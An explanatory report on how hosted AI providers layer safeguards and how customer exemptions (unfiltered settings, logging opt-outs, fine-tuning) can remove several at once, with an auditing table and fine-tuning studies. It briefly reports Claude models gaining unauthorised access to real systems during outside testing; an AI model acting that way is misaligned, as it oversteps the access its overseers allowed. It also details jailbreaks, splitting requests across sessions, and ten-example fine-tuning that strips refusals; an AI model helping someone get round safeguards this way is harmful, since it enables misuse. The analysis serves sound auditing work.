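# Customer exemptions that remove several AI safeguards at once

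## Safeguard layers on hosted AI models and the exemptions customers can obtain

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it through a chat application or a programming interface (an API). Every request passes through systems the provider controls, so the provider can add several protections against misuse. It can check who opens an account, train the model to decline harmful requests, run separate software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and analyse stored traffic afterwards. Each of these protections is a safeguard layer, meant to stop or reveal misuse even if the others fail.

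Providers weaken some of these layers for some customers, usually for good reasons. A company that tests other firms' computer security needs the model to answer questions about attacks that it should refuse to answer for ordinary users. A law firm may have a duty to its clients not to leave their files with an outside company. Exemptions can cause trouble when one customer has several, because the provider may be relying on one layer to make up for the absence of another when it has removed both.

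Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a layered safeguard design when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The main documents are its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Both deal with safeguards meant to stop the models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since changed parts of the design, but the documents remain a useful example because the company explained what it expected each layer to do and where it expected weaknesses.

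### The path of a harmful request

In 2025, Anthropic planned for roughly the case of a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants a model's help in producing a biological weapon. The company expected such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so its safeguards had to make sustained help hard to get, and an occasional leaked fact mattered less.

A provider can first stop a malicious customer when the account opens, by checking details that the conversation doesn't contain, such as the customer's country, payment details or identity document. The model itself cannot verify a statement like "I run a licensed laboratory". Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its restricted models, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Account checks can compensate for that weakness, but people evade them too. Anthropic's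 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes developers in Russia who routed their traffic through rented servers to evade its geographic controls. It also describes extortionists who spent roughly three weeks using an API key stolen from a business to attack other organisations. Anyone who uses a stolen key also gets any exemptions its owner had.

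Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests that reach it. It can cover harms for which nobody has built a dedicated filter. For example, the separate filters on Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. However, users can get around refusal training with jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to disregard its training. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that many effective jailbreaks were publicly known and worked against the refusals of most models then available. Refusal training alone would probably not have delayed our would-be attacker for long.

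Real-time classifiers are separate models that scan requests and answers as they pass and can block them. For Opus 4's classifiers, Anthropic first listed which uses were prohibited, which were permissible but close to the danger, and which were clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of all three and trained language models on them to block harmful exchanges and allow the rest. Checking the output matters as much as checking the input, because a disguised question may get past both the model and the input classifier, but a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous material.

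The best public evidence on this layer from 2025 is a challenge in which participants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautioned that these were earlier classifiers and that the smaller ones it put into production might be less robust. The 50-hour figure is also out of date. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 pairings of a question with a production classifier. It said the system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounty programme. Anthropic built the system for its own testing, but an attacker with comparable tools would no longer need much skill or patience.

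Offline monitoring is the later analysis of stored traffic, by software or people, to find misuse spread over many requests. Because no user is waiting for the result, the provider can use slower and more capable models. In an Anthropic plan from October 2024, an inexpensive model would scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. However, the user already has the answer by the time anyone analyses it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of what monitoring can find by looking across requests. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works.

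Two cases in the 2026 misuse review show why it matters to look across exchanges. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests, and the group split the work over many sessions so that none revealed its purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods for what were probably Russian defence customers, and Anthropic noted that each request (a price quote, a tender document, a supplier search) looked mundane by itself. In both cases, a classifier that judges one exchange at a time has little evidence of the user's purpose.

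Anthropic's view of offline monitoring has shifted. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring in its defences against chemical and biological weapons because the results had not been actionable enough. Four months later, it began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models so that it could look for patterns of misuse. The two positions can be reconciled because the February passage concerned the discovery of jailbreaks, which the company was also learning about from paid outside testers. The June policy was also aimed at espionage and extortion campaigns, which outside testers would not uncover.

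The last step is enforcement, in which the provider can warn the customer or suspend or close the account. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. A ban shuts the person out until they open another account, while a classifier only stops one exchange and the person can rephrase. But a ban can come too late. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude by the time Anthropic banned it. Enforcement also requires evidence from a classifier alert, a monitoring result or an outside tip.

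### Customer status and exemption

A customer status is a standing the provider has granted, such as a contract type, a billing type, a verified identity or an approved purpose. An exemption is a setting or contract term that weakens or switches off a safeguard layer for a given customer. People tend to use words like "enterprise" or "trusted tester" for both, but many statuses carry no exemption. Auditors need to distinguish the two because an exemption changes what happens to a customer's requests, while a status records what the provider knows or has agreed about the customer.

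Commercial statuses come from a customer's business relationship with the provider, such as an enterprise contract, monthly invoicing or a dedicated sales manager. They help somewhat with safety because the provider knows the customer's legal name and has someone to call about unusual activity on an API key. But the provider learns very little about what people in the organisation intend to do with the model.

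Other statuses depend on a verified identity or purpose. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which eases safeguards for security professionals, asks individuals for government identification and organisations for their registration details. Both must also describe their security work. These checks are much closer to what a safeguard designer needs to know, but the judgement is made at one point in time, and the applicant may later hire new staff or lose control of a key.

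In practice, access can depend on both verification and commercial status. The programme offers three levels of access, and a verified organisation can reach the upper two only if it has an enterprise or API account. This requirement is partly about technical control, because enterprise administrators can give access to particular roles, whereas an approval on the smaller Team plan applies to every user.

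### Four exemptions and the reasons customers ask for them

Four exemptions matter most when safeguards come off together.

| Exemption | What the provider changes | Layer it chiefly weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning access | The customer may train the model further on its own data | Refusal training |
| Reduced filtering | Classifiers stop blocking some or all topics | Real-time classifiers |
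| Reduced refusals | The customer gets a version of the model that declines less | Refusal training |
| No-retention terms, or zero data retention (ZDR) | The provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing | Offline monitoring |

Customers usually want fine-tuning access for ordinary reasons, such as getting a model to follow a house format or use specialist vocabulary. Providers worry that further training can weaken the model's refusals. Anthropic's baseline protections include filtering the customer's training data for harmful material and testing the resulting model. Anthropic switches these tools off in very few cases, which it describes as especially low-risk and involving company personnel.

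Many requests for fewer filters and refusals come from security testers. A tester who wants to confirm that a flaw is real often has to write working attack code, and that code looks the same whoever asks for it. Researchers who measure a model's dangerous abilities have a related need, because safeguards would hide those abilities. A model with reduced safeguards can cause problems even when the customer is honest. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* after three incidents in outside organisations' environments in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company then asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions.

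Biological research raises the same difficulty, since work on vaccines and work on weapons can draw on much of the same knowledge. Stronger filters make the difficulty worse by raising more false alarms. In one 2025 experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53% but increased false alarms on certain sets of test questions, including one of graduate-level biology, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Each improvement of that kind gives more scientists a reason to ask for an exemption. By February 2026, one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and Anthropic expected to grant more over time. Users of its separate product for people with US security clearances could also work without the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions.

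Sometimes a provider offers the exemption as a separate product. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards against high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was still restricted to vetted partners. The phrase "safeguards lifted" can refer to classifiers, refusals or both, so an auditor should ask which were removed.

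Unlike security testers and biologists, who want the model to tell them more, customers who seek no-retention terms want the provider to keep less of their data. Lawyers hold privileged documents, banks hold non-public information about companies, and drug makers hold safety reports about patients. Rules often restrict who may see such material, and retention could expose it to reviewers at the AI company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated businesses understood the case for retention but still found it difficult to use models that required it. A pharmaceutical company may well want both no-retention terms and a model that tells it more.

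### What makes exemptions correlated

Correlated exemptions are exemptions that the same customers hold more often than chance would produce. To make this exact, take a defined population of customers and two exemptions, A and B. Write P(A) for the share of customers who hold A, P(B) for the share who hold B, and P(A and B) for the share who hold both. The exemptions are correlated when

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

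An equivalent test is whether customers who hold A are more likely to hold B than customers in general are.

A customer's status can make exemptions overlap more often than chance would predict. For example, a hypothetical provider has 1,000 customers, and only the 100 with enterprise contracts may apply for exemptions. Half of those 100 obtain reduced filtering and half obtain no-retention terms. The provider decides on each exemption independently, so about 25 customers end up with both. Each exemption is held by 5% of all customers, so if the exemptions were spread at random across all 1,000, the expected number with both would be 2.5. The actual number is ten times that because only enterprise customers can apply.

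The choice of population can hide a correlation between exemptions. An auditor who looked only at the 100 enterprise customers would find 25 with both exemptions, exactly the number expected by chance in that group, and might conclude that there was no correlation. The result also depends on the unit counted, because the life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions is one organisation but could account for most of the exempt users. Anyone who reports a correlation should therefore state whether they counted organisations, individual users or API keys.

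The correlation can also arise because the same customers need both exemptions. If drug makers tend to want both reduced filtering and no-retention terms, the two will occur together even where no single status qualifies a customer for both.

### How exemptions come to coincide

Approving a customer for a programme can change more than one safeguard layer at once. Anthropic's cyber programme seems to work this way. A single approval adjusts the safeguards to the customer's level of access. Anthropic warns approved users that, while it refines its safeguards, they may still meet some model refusals and some classifier blocks on permitted work, which implies that approval should ease both layers. One practical argument for bundling exemptions is that a penetration tester gains little if the classifier lets a question through but the model refuses to answer it. The drawback is that one mistaken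 approval affects both layers.

Elsewhere, one status only makes a customer eligible for several exemptions, and the provider approves each separately. A second reviewer can then object, but only if that reviewer can see what the first one granted. The same cyber programme shows how a provider's policy on combining exemptions can change. In April 2026 the application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, stated that organisations with zero data retention were not currently eligible. By October the programme still generally required data retention, but an organisation with a separate retention exemption for the most capable models could use the programme with zero data retention for its own internal work.

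In other cases, one exemption disables another safeguard without a separate decision to remove it. When a customer is allowed to fine-tune a model, the training may weaken the model's refusals even if nobody intends it. Zero data retention is the clearest example. A provider that agrees to it may still want to detect misuse, and can still run classifiers on each exchange as it passes. But once the text is deleted, the provider cannot compare requests over time or across accounts. Anthropic itself argues that it is not enough to analyse each interaction separately and then discard the data.

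Deletion can also undermine the reasoning behind an earlier exemption. When Anthropic exempted vetted users from its classifiers in 2025, it relied on compensating controls, which are protections added to make up for the one removed. Its policy listed user vetting, secure access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response as examples. Zero data retention removes the logs and, with them, most of the monitoring. Anthropic also reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on for an exempt customer if it identified misuse, but that right is much less useful if the provider has kept no data to check for misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been working on this problem. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a system that, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), monitors for safety without retaining prompts and outputs. Anthropic's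 system keeps the monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. Until that system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

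## Listing which customer status removes which safeguard

An auditor can look for overlapping exemptions by drawing up a table with a row for each customer status and a column for each safeguard layer. Each cell gets one of four marks:

- Removed: the provider does not run the layer for these customers, or lets them switch it off.
- Weakened: the layer still runs but catches less.
- Kept: some positive evidence, such as a published term or a test, indicates that the layer still applies.
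- Unknown: nobody has checked, or the terms allow more than one reading.

When a contract doesn't mention a safeguard, its cell should say "unknown" rather than "kept" until someone asks the provider or runs a test, because a clause about one safeguard, such as filters, isn't evidence about another, such as monitoring.

The table should start with a customer who has no special status, because providers sometimes change what ordinary customers get. If a customer can hold two approvals at once, the combination needs its own row, because each approval may look harmless by itself.

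Offline monitoring usually needs two columns, because a provider can stop storing a customer's prompts and still flag that customer's traffic. One column covers automated flagging, in which software scores traffic as it passes and alerts the provider without blocking anything. The other covers prompt storage and human review of the stored prompts.

Each mark also needs a note of how the safeguard is removed, which models and services the removal covers, and the date of the terms. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, the two examples used here, both rent out AI models over the internet. The dates matter because between 2024 and 2026 both companies rewrote their published terms on who may turn off filters and whose prompts they log.

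### Google Cloud's billing route

Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through a Google Cloud service that it called Vertex AI until recently. A content filter runs beside the model and covers four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and "dangerous content", which includes help with obtaining harmful goods or services. For each category, the filter estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. The customer chooses the threshold for blocking. Under the setting BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, the filter blocks an answer only if it scores high. Under BLOCK_NONE, the filter blocks nothing but still calculates the scores and passes them to the customer.

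Google restricted the BLOCK_NONE safety setting on Vertex AI. In the forum thread *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, a user quoted the error message that developers got if they requested the setting without permission. According to the message, customers could get access by asking a Google account team to add them to an allowlist or by switching to monthly invoiced billing. Another user posted the same message in *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework*, after getting it while trying to grade a model's answers with Google's own tools.

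Invoiced billing means that Google sends the customer a bill instead of charging a card automatically. The game developer who started the first thread found that, to qualify, a business had to be at least a year old, expect to spend at least $40,000 a year on Google Cloud, and be in a country where Google offered invoicing. None of these conditions concerns what the customer would do with an unfiltered model. Another participant explained the requirement by saying that invoicing gives Google "a legal entity that they can hold responsible for actions". This offers some protection against a company that plans to misuse the model, but much less against a dishonest employee or a thief with the company's API key.

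The same billing type also exempted customers from prompt logging. Under Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* terms, last updated in August 2025, Google used automated classifiers to detect possible violations of its policies. If they found activity that needed investigation, Google could log the customer's prompts for up to 30 days. Google employees might then read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. This logging applied only to customers who were on Google's standard online terms and had no invoiced billing account. Customers subject to logging could request an exception through a form.

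A customer who switched to monthly invoices could therefore turn off the filter and was no longer subject to logging, without having to ask for either. The single approval for this switch was a decision about credit and spending, so perhaps no one at Google ever considered the two safeguards together.

Google already offered each exemption separately. The allowlist gave a customer the filter setting without removing logging, and the opt-out form removed only logging. Google could have stopped granting both exemptions through billing, and customers with a good reason for either one could still have obtained it.

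It is uncertain how long invoicing had both effects at once, because the logging terms are dated but the forum posts that describe the filter route are not. One thread, *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help*, concerns a model from 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025 and now leaves the filter off by default for that model and its successors. The filter route probably still mattered for older models during at least part of 2025, and would have mattered less as customers moved to newer ones.

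Whether a customer needed approval to turn off the filter also depended on the service. A participant in the Gemini 1.5 Pro thread pointed out that developers using Google AI Studio could select BLOCK_NONE without approval. A single row for "Gemini" would have been wrong for either AI Studio or Vertex AI, and anyone who looked only at Vertex AI would have overestimated how hard it was to get the model without its filter.

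Exemption from logging was also narrower than full zero data retention. Google Cloud said in 2025 that it cached customers' inputs for up to 24 hours unless they disabled caching. If a customer connected a model to Google Search, Google stored the prompts and answers for 30 days, and the customer could not prevent this. Google said it kept these copies to speed up responses, produce search results and debug. It did not list detecting misuse as a reason, so the monitoring cell for an invoiced customer should still be marked "removed", even though Google kept some of the customer's text.

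### Google's 2026 terms

Google has since changed both the filter and the logging terms. In Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models is OFF, which disables configurable blocking and returns no scores. BLOCK_NONE also disables this blocking but returns scores. It is still restricted, so customers may need permission to use it. If Google's auditors counted unfiltered customers by listing those with permission for BLOCK_NONE, they would miss almost all the customers whose models run unfiltered by default.

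The documentation is somewhat inconsistent about the default. The instructions for sending requests directly over the web still list it as blocking at medium and above, which may be left over from older models. A test request would show which default a given model has. For customers who turn the filter back on, the choice of interface also matters, because the programming interface normally uses both the likelihood and the severity of harm, whereas Google's web console uses only likelihood. A threshold set in the console could let through text that is unlikely to cause harm but would cause severe harm if it did.

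Customers cannot turn off the filters for child sexual abuse material or for sensitive personal information. Google Cloud also describes a default protection against reproducing copyrighted text. None of these targets weapons or computer attacks. The category closest to those harms, "dangerous content", is off by default. Google recommends the default protection for workflows where the customer expects no malicious input, and warns that motivated attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks.

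Google may run other filters that it does not describe. Several users in the Gemini 1.5 Pro thread had set all four categories to BLOCK_NONE and still had prompts blocked, with "other" as the only reason given. Google uses that label for every reason without a label of its own, including unsupported languages, so outsiders can't tell whether another safety filter blocked the prompts.

The model's refusal training should still apply when the filter is off, because Google describes the filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. Jailbreaks can get around that training, however.

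Google has also stopped exempting customers from logging based on how they are billed. Under its 2026 terms for ordinary Gemini models, Google Cloud applies prompt logging to customers on the standard online terms and may keep the logs for up to 90 days, three times as long as before. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract typical of larger organisations, are exempt by default. The 2025 wording already excluded customers who were not on the online terms, so the change most affected those who used the online terms but paid by invoice, who lost their exemption. Google has stricter rules for its cyber-permissive model and for some models from other developers.

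With the filter off for everyone, the correlation between the two exemptions disappears. Let A be the absence of the filter and B the exemption from logging. If nobody turns the filter back on, P(A) = 1, and so

P(A and B) = P(B) = P(A) × P(B).

At the hypothetical provider described earlier, 25 of the 50 customers with no-retention terms also had reduced filtering. If that provider switched off its filter for all 1,000 of its customers, all 50 would lack both safeguards, which is also the number expected by chance. The measured correlation would disappear, but safety would not improve, because the number of customers without either safeguard would double from 25 to 50.

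Google's current arrangement fits none of the three ways in which exemptions come to coincide. The master agreement removes logging for some customers, and the filter is now off by default unless a customer turns it back on. Lacking the filter is no longer really an exemption, because ordinary customers lack it too. An auditor who compared master-agreement customers only with other customers would find one difference, the logging, and could easily overlook the missing filter.

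### Microsoft's managed customers

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and some others through its Azure cloud, with content filters it now calls "guardrails". In 2024 these covered violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and by default they blocked material of medium or high severity. Any customer may adjust the thresholds, but only customers approved by Microsoft may turn the guardrails partly or fully off.

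Abuse monitoring is a separate process. According to Microsoft, classifiers first score prompts and answers for harmful content. Other software then examines the customer's pattern of use, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer keeps attempting jailbreaks. A language model usually reviews a sample of the flagged material. If that review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain, Microsoft employees may read the material. Microsoft emails the customer about confirmed abuse and can suspend access if the customer doesn't deal with it.

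Under its 2026 terms, Microsoft offers modified guardrails and modified abuse monitoring only to customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme. Being a managed customer removes no safeguard by itself, because each exemption has its own form and Microsoft approves each separately.

A Microsoft employee posting as Laziz, in *How to Disable Content Filter in Azure OpenAI Resource* (2024), explained that the company limited the filter exemption to customers with dedicated account teams in order to avoid misuse. An account team is probably better placed than a billing department to ask what a customer intends to do. Microsoft's 2024 help page *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* said that other customers could not join this group, known as managed customers, at the time.

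As with the hypothetical provider, this shared eligibility produces a correlation even if the two reviews are independent, and its size depends only on how many customers are eligible. Let m be the share of all customers who are eligible. Suppose Microsoft approves a share a of them for modified guardrails and a share b for modified monitoring. Then P(A) = ma, P(B) = mb and P(A and B) = mab, so

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = mab / (m²ab) = 1/m.

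If one customer in fifty were eligible, customers would hold both exemptions fifty times as often as expected by chance. Using two forms does not reduce this figure, which falls only if Microsoft widens eligibility or its reviewers become less willing to grant one exemption to a customer who already has the other. Microsoft does not specify in its terms whether reviewers of one form can see the outcome of the other.

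### Whether one form once covered both

By the end of 2023, Microsoft customers were applying for the two exemptions together. Mihaylova (2023) wrote in *Azure Open AI* on behalf of a customer that supports people in crisis and was building a chatbot for reporting abuse. The filters reacted to words such as "fight" and "sex", so the customer had applied to change both the filters and the abuse monitoring. The application form appeared to restrict the chatbot to internal users, which would have made it useless for the public. Such a restriction belongs in the table beside the mark, since far fewer people can use the model when the exemption covers only an internal tool.

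The best evidence for a combined form is a September 2024 post on Microsoft's developer blog, *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio* (carlottacaste, 2024), which explains how to change the filters. The full text, republished by D365Hub, directs readers to a form titled "Modified Content Filters and Abuse Monitoring". A customer who wanted only the filters off would have reached a form whose title mentioned both exemptions.

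However, Microsoft's help page on filters, also from 2024, names a form for filters alone. The blog's link may have been out of date when the post appeared. Microsoft's mid-2024 terms, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, had separate links for the two exemptions, although both could have led to the same form. By late 2024, Microsoft's *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service* referred to "forms" in the plural. In June 2025, a customer posting as Eight quoted questions from a form that dealt only with abuse monitoring (Eight, 2025, *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form*).

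One form probably covered both exemptions for a time, but the dates are unclear. A combined form would have brought Microsoft closer to changing several safeguard layers with a single approval, though a reviewer could still have approved only one of the two exemptions.

### What modified abuse monitoring leaves in place

Microsoft's monitoring exemption has become less drastic since 2024. According to *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, from around the middle of that year, Microsoft stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It stored none for customers with an approved exemption, and explained that this made human review impossible. A bank that wanted Microsoft to keep no copies of its documents therefore also lost human review, whether or not it objected to such review.

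In November 2024, Microsoft announced in *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* that language models could monitor use of the service without human reviewers. Under the current terms, Microsoft still doesn't store exempt customers' prompts or have employees review them, but software may examine each exchange as it happens. If the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of future restrictions.

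Automated review is a useful compensating control, but Microsoft says only that it "may" take place. Microsoft also warns that without human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate". Human reviewers normally step in when the software is unsure, so the exemption removes them from the hardest cases. Microsoft doesn't estimate how much less accurate detection becomes.

On the support forum, a Microsoft moderator gave a different account, telling Eight that opting out disabled the automated tools as well as the human reviewers. Microsoft's published terms are the better source on this point. The moderator also suggested steps the customer should take in return, such as running its own content filters and keeping detailed logs of prompts and answers. These steps would help a customer that had also turned off Microsoft's guardrails, but that customer would then be doing most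 of its own monitoring.

In its 2024 terms, Microsoft described the monitoring exemption as being for customers with sensitive data "where the likelihood of harmful outputs and/or misuse is low". Few customers who also had the guardrails off seem likely to have met that condition, since they usually want them off for work involving material that the guardrails would block. Microsoft's more recent descriptions mention only that the data is sensitive and that the customer does not want Microsoft to store it or has no right to allow it. The application form may still ask about the likelihood of misuse, but customers reading the public terms would not learn that it matters.

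### The completed table

The table below covers the terms discussed so far. "Real-time filter" means the filter that customers can configure and excludes filters that Google never lets them switch off. The first four rows combine Google's August 2025 logging terms with the filter rules for its older models.

| Terms | Customer status or approval | Refusal training | Real-time filter | Automated flagging | Stored prompts and human review |
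|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025, older models | Online terms, no invoicing | Kept | Kept; customer may loosen it | Kept | Kept |
| Google, 2025, older models | Allowlist for BLOCK_NONE | Kept | Removed if customer chooses | Kept | Kept |
| Google, 2025, older models | Approved logging opt-out | Kept | Kept; customer may loosen it | Kept | Removed |
| Google, 2025, older models | Monthly invoiced billing | Kept | Removed if customer chooses | Kept | Removed automatically |
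| Google, 2026, newer models | Online terms | Kept | Removed by default | Kept | Kept |
| Google, 2026, newer models | Cloud Master Agreement | Kept | Removed by default | Unknown | Removed by default |
| Microsoft, 2026 | No special status | Kept | Kept; customer may loosen it | Kept | Kept |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Managed customer, no further approval | Kept | Kept; customer may loosen it | Kept | Kept |
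| Microsoft, 2026 | Managed, guardrails approval | Kept | Removed if customer chooses | Unknown | Kept |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Managed, monitoring approval | Kept | Kept; customer may loosen it | Weakened | Removed |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Managed, both approvals | Kept | Removed if customer chooses | Unknown | Removed |

The refusal column is the same throughout because both companies run their filters separately from the model, and neither mentions changing the model in these terms. This is an inference that needs testing on real accounts. The entry would differ for Anthropic's cyber programme, where approval seems to relax both refusals and classifiers.

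Microsoft has "unknown" marks because its guardrails and abuse monitoring may be linked. Its monitoring software uses classifier scores to spot suspicious patterns. In 2024, a customer with full control could stop the filter from blocking but leave its scores running, or switch off both. Microsoft doesn't explain whether its monitoring also gets scores from another source. If there is no other source, a customer who switches off both also weakens the monitoring, even without applying for the monitoring exemption.

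Google also doesn't explain whether its abuse detectors keep running when the filter is set to OFF. They probably do, because otherwise nothing would trigger its monitoring on any newer model under default settings, so the row for online terms is marked "kept". Google is less clear about master-agreement customers. It first limits the whole monitoring process to customers on the online terms, then mentions only an exemption from logging. Even if software still flags master-agreement customers, Google doesn't explain what an employee could do with an alert when there is no logged prompt to read.

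### How many customers hold both exemptions

Public terms show which combinations are possible, but neither company publishes how many customers hold them, and there are only hints of demand. In October 2024, a Microsoft moderator posted and then answered the question *How to Disable Content Filter and Abuse Monitoring in Azure OpenAI* (ManoharLakkoju, 2024), describing it as part of a series based on common customer issues. Some customers evidently wanted both safeguards disabled, but the post doesn't show how many received both exemptions.

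The companies don't publish how many customers have each exemption. Even if they did, outsiders could only work out limits on how many have both, which can't exceed the smaller of the two totals. Among 500 or more customers, if 300 had modified guardrails and 200 had modified monitoring, between 0 and 200 would have both. That range is too wide to be much use for estimating risk.

The companies should be able to find the exact number in their own records. Microsoft, for instance, marks each Azure resource where it has turned off prompt storage, and the resource's owner can see the mark. For newer Gemini models, Google would need to count the master-agreement customers who have left the filter at its default. That number could be large, since keeping the default requires no action.

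## What fine-tuning access does to refusals, filters and monitoring

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike the filter settings and logging terms in the table above. It can weaken the model's refusals even if every example in the customer's data is harmless.

### From training file to working model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual steps. The customer writes example prompts with the answers it wants, uploads them as a file and chooses a base model. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and suggests starting with 50. Its software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to make its output more like the examples. The customer tests the result and calls it through the same API as any other model. Because the customer never receives the weights, the provider can still apply its filters and monitoring to the new model.

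A provider can screen the training file before fine-tuning and test the finished model before anyone uses it. OpenAI does both. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user quoted the error message for a blocked file. The stated reason was too many examples that violated OpenAI's policies or an attempt to create outputs that would. The user had already run every line through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them, so OpenAI's screening of training files seems to differ from the public tool. This makes it harder for attackers to test a file in advance, but honest customers have to guess what to fix.

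After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, hate and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Whether a model passes depends partly on when it is tested. A user in the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* retrained on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Auditors should therefore record the date of a pass as well as the result.

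OpenAI also saves a usable copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the training data. An auditor should ask whether the safety test covers all three copies or only the last one, since the copies can differ in how often they refuse.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Training pursues only the goal that the customer's file defines. If x is a prompt from the file, y is the customer's preferred answer and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, training adjusts the weights to reduce

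L = −average of log π(y | x) over the file.

A fine-tuning file of harmless examples contains no requests that the model should refuse. The training loss therefore doesn't penalize an adjustment that improves the model's answers about invoices but also weakens its refusals.

A model refuses in two steps: it recognises that a request is harmful, then turns that recognition into a refusal. Researchers increasingly think that fine-tuning damages the second step more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal, and that this explains why refusals are both easy to lose and possible to restore. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that, after harmless training, models that take spoken input still detected harm internally but refused less. If this is right, a provider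 has a decent chance of repairing a customer's model, and a monitor that reads the model's internal state may still find a usable signal.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the damage depends on the content of the data or whether any further training would cause it. They had a small Llama model answer the questions from two ordinary instruction datasets. Training the model on its own answers did much less harm than training it on the datasets' human-written answers. The damage seems to depend on how much the examples differ from what the model would have written anyway. Many customers fine-tune a model precisely because they want it to write differently, for example to follow a house format.

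### How much refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) made the problem widely known. In a policy brief published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), they report that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model then helped with many kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered. They concluded that the training had broadly removed the model's guardrails rather than taught it new harmful behaviour. They also found a smaller loss of safety after training on ordinary, general-purpose data.

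Fraser and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary data more thoroughly. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public instruction datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Including the runs on self-generated answers, this produced 150 versions. They then gave each version 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

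Training on the human-written answers substantially increased the share of unsafe requests fulfilled in every case, but the size of the increase was less predictable. With the same data and settings, one version of the Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the random seed. A test of one training run therefore covers only that run, and a new test is needed if the customer retrains on the same file.

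Later work on newer models also suggests testing each fine-tuned model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with their base models. Behaviour often shifted, but in different directions and by different amounts, and in many categories of misbehaviour the spread between models was larger than the average shift. Some customers' models will come out safer than the base model, but a provider can't tell which ones from the average for the model family.

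Fine-tuning on even a narrow technical dataset can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. The paper also proposes a training method that protects the internal structure behind refusals. With this method, the models kept much more of their safety and their mathematics scores stayed competitive. On a hosted service, the provider runs the training software, so it could adopt such a method without requiring anything from the customer.

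All these open models are much smaller than the best hosted ones, so the percentages may not apply to hosted models. But fine-tuning has consistently weakened refusals across several model families from 2023 to 2026, which is enough reason to mark refusal training as "weakened" for any fine-tuned model until a test of that model shows otherwise.

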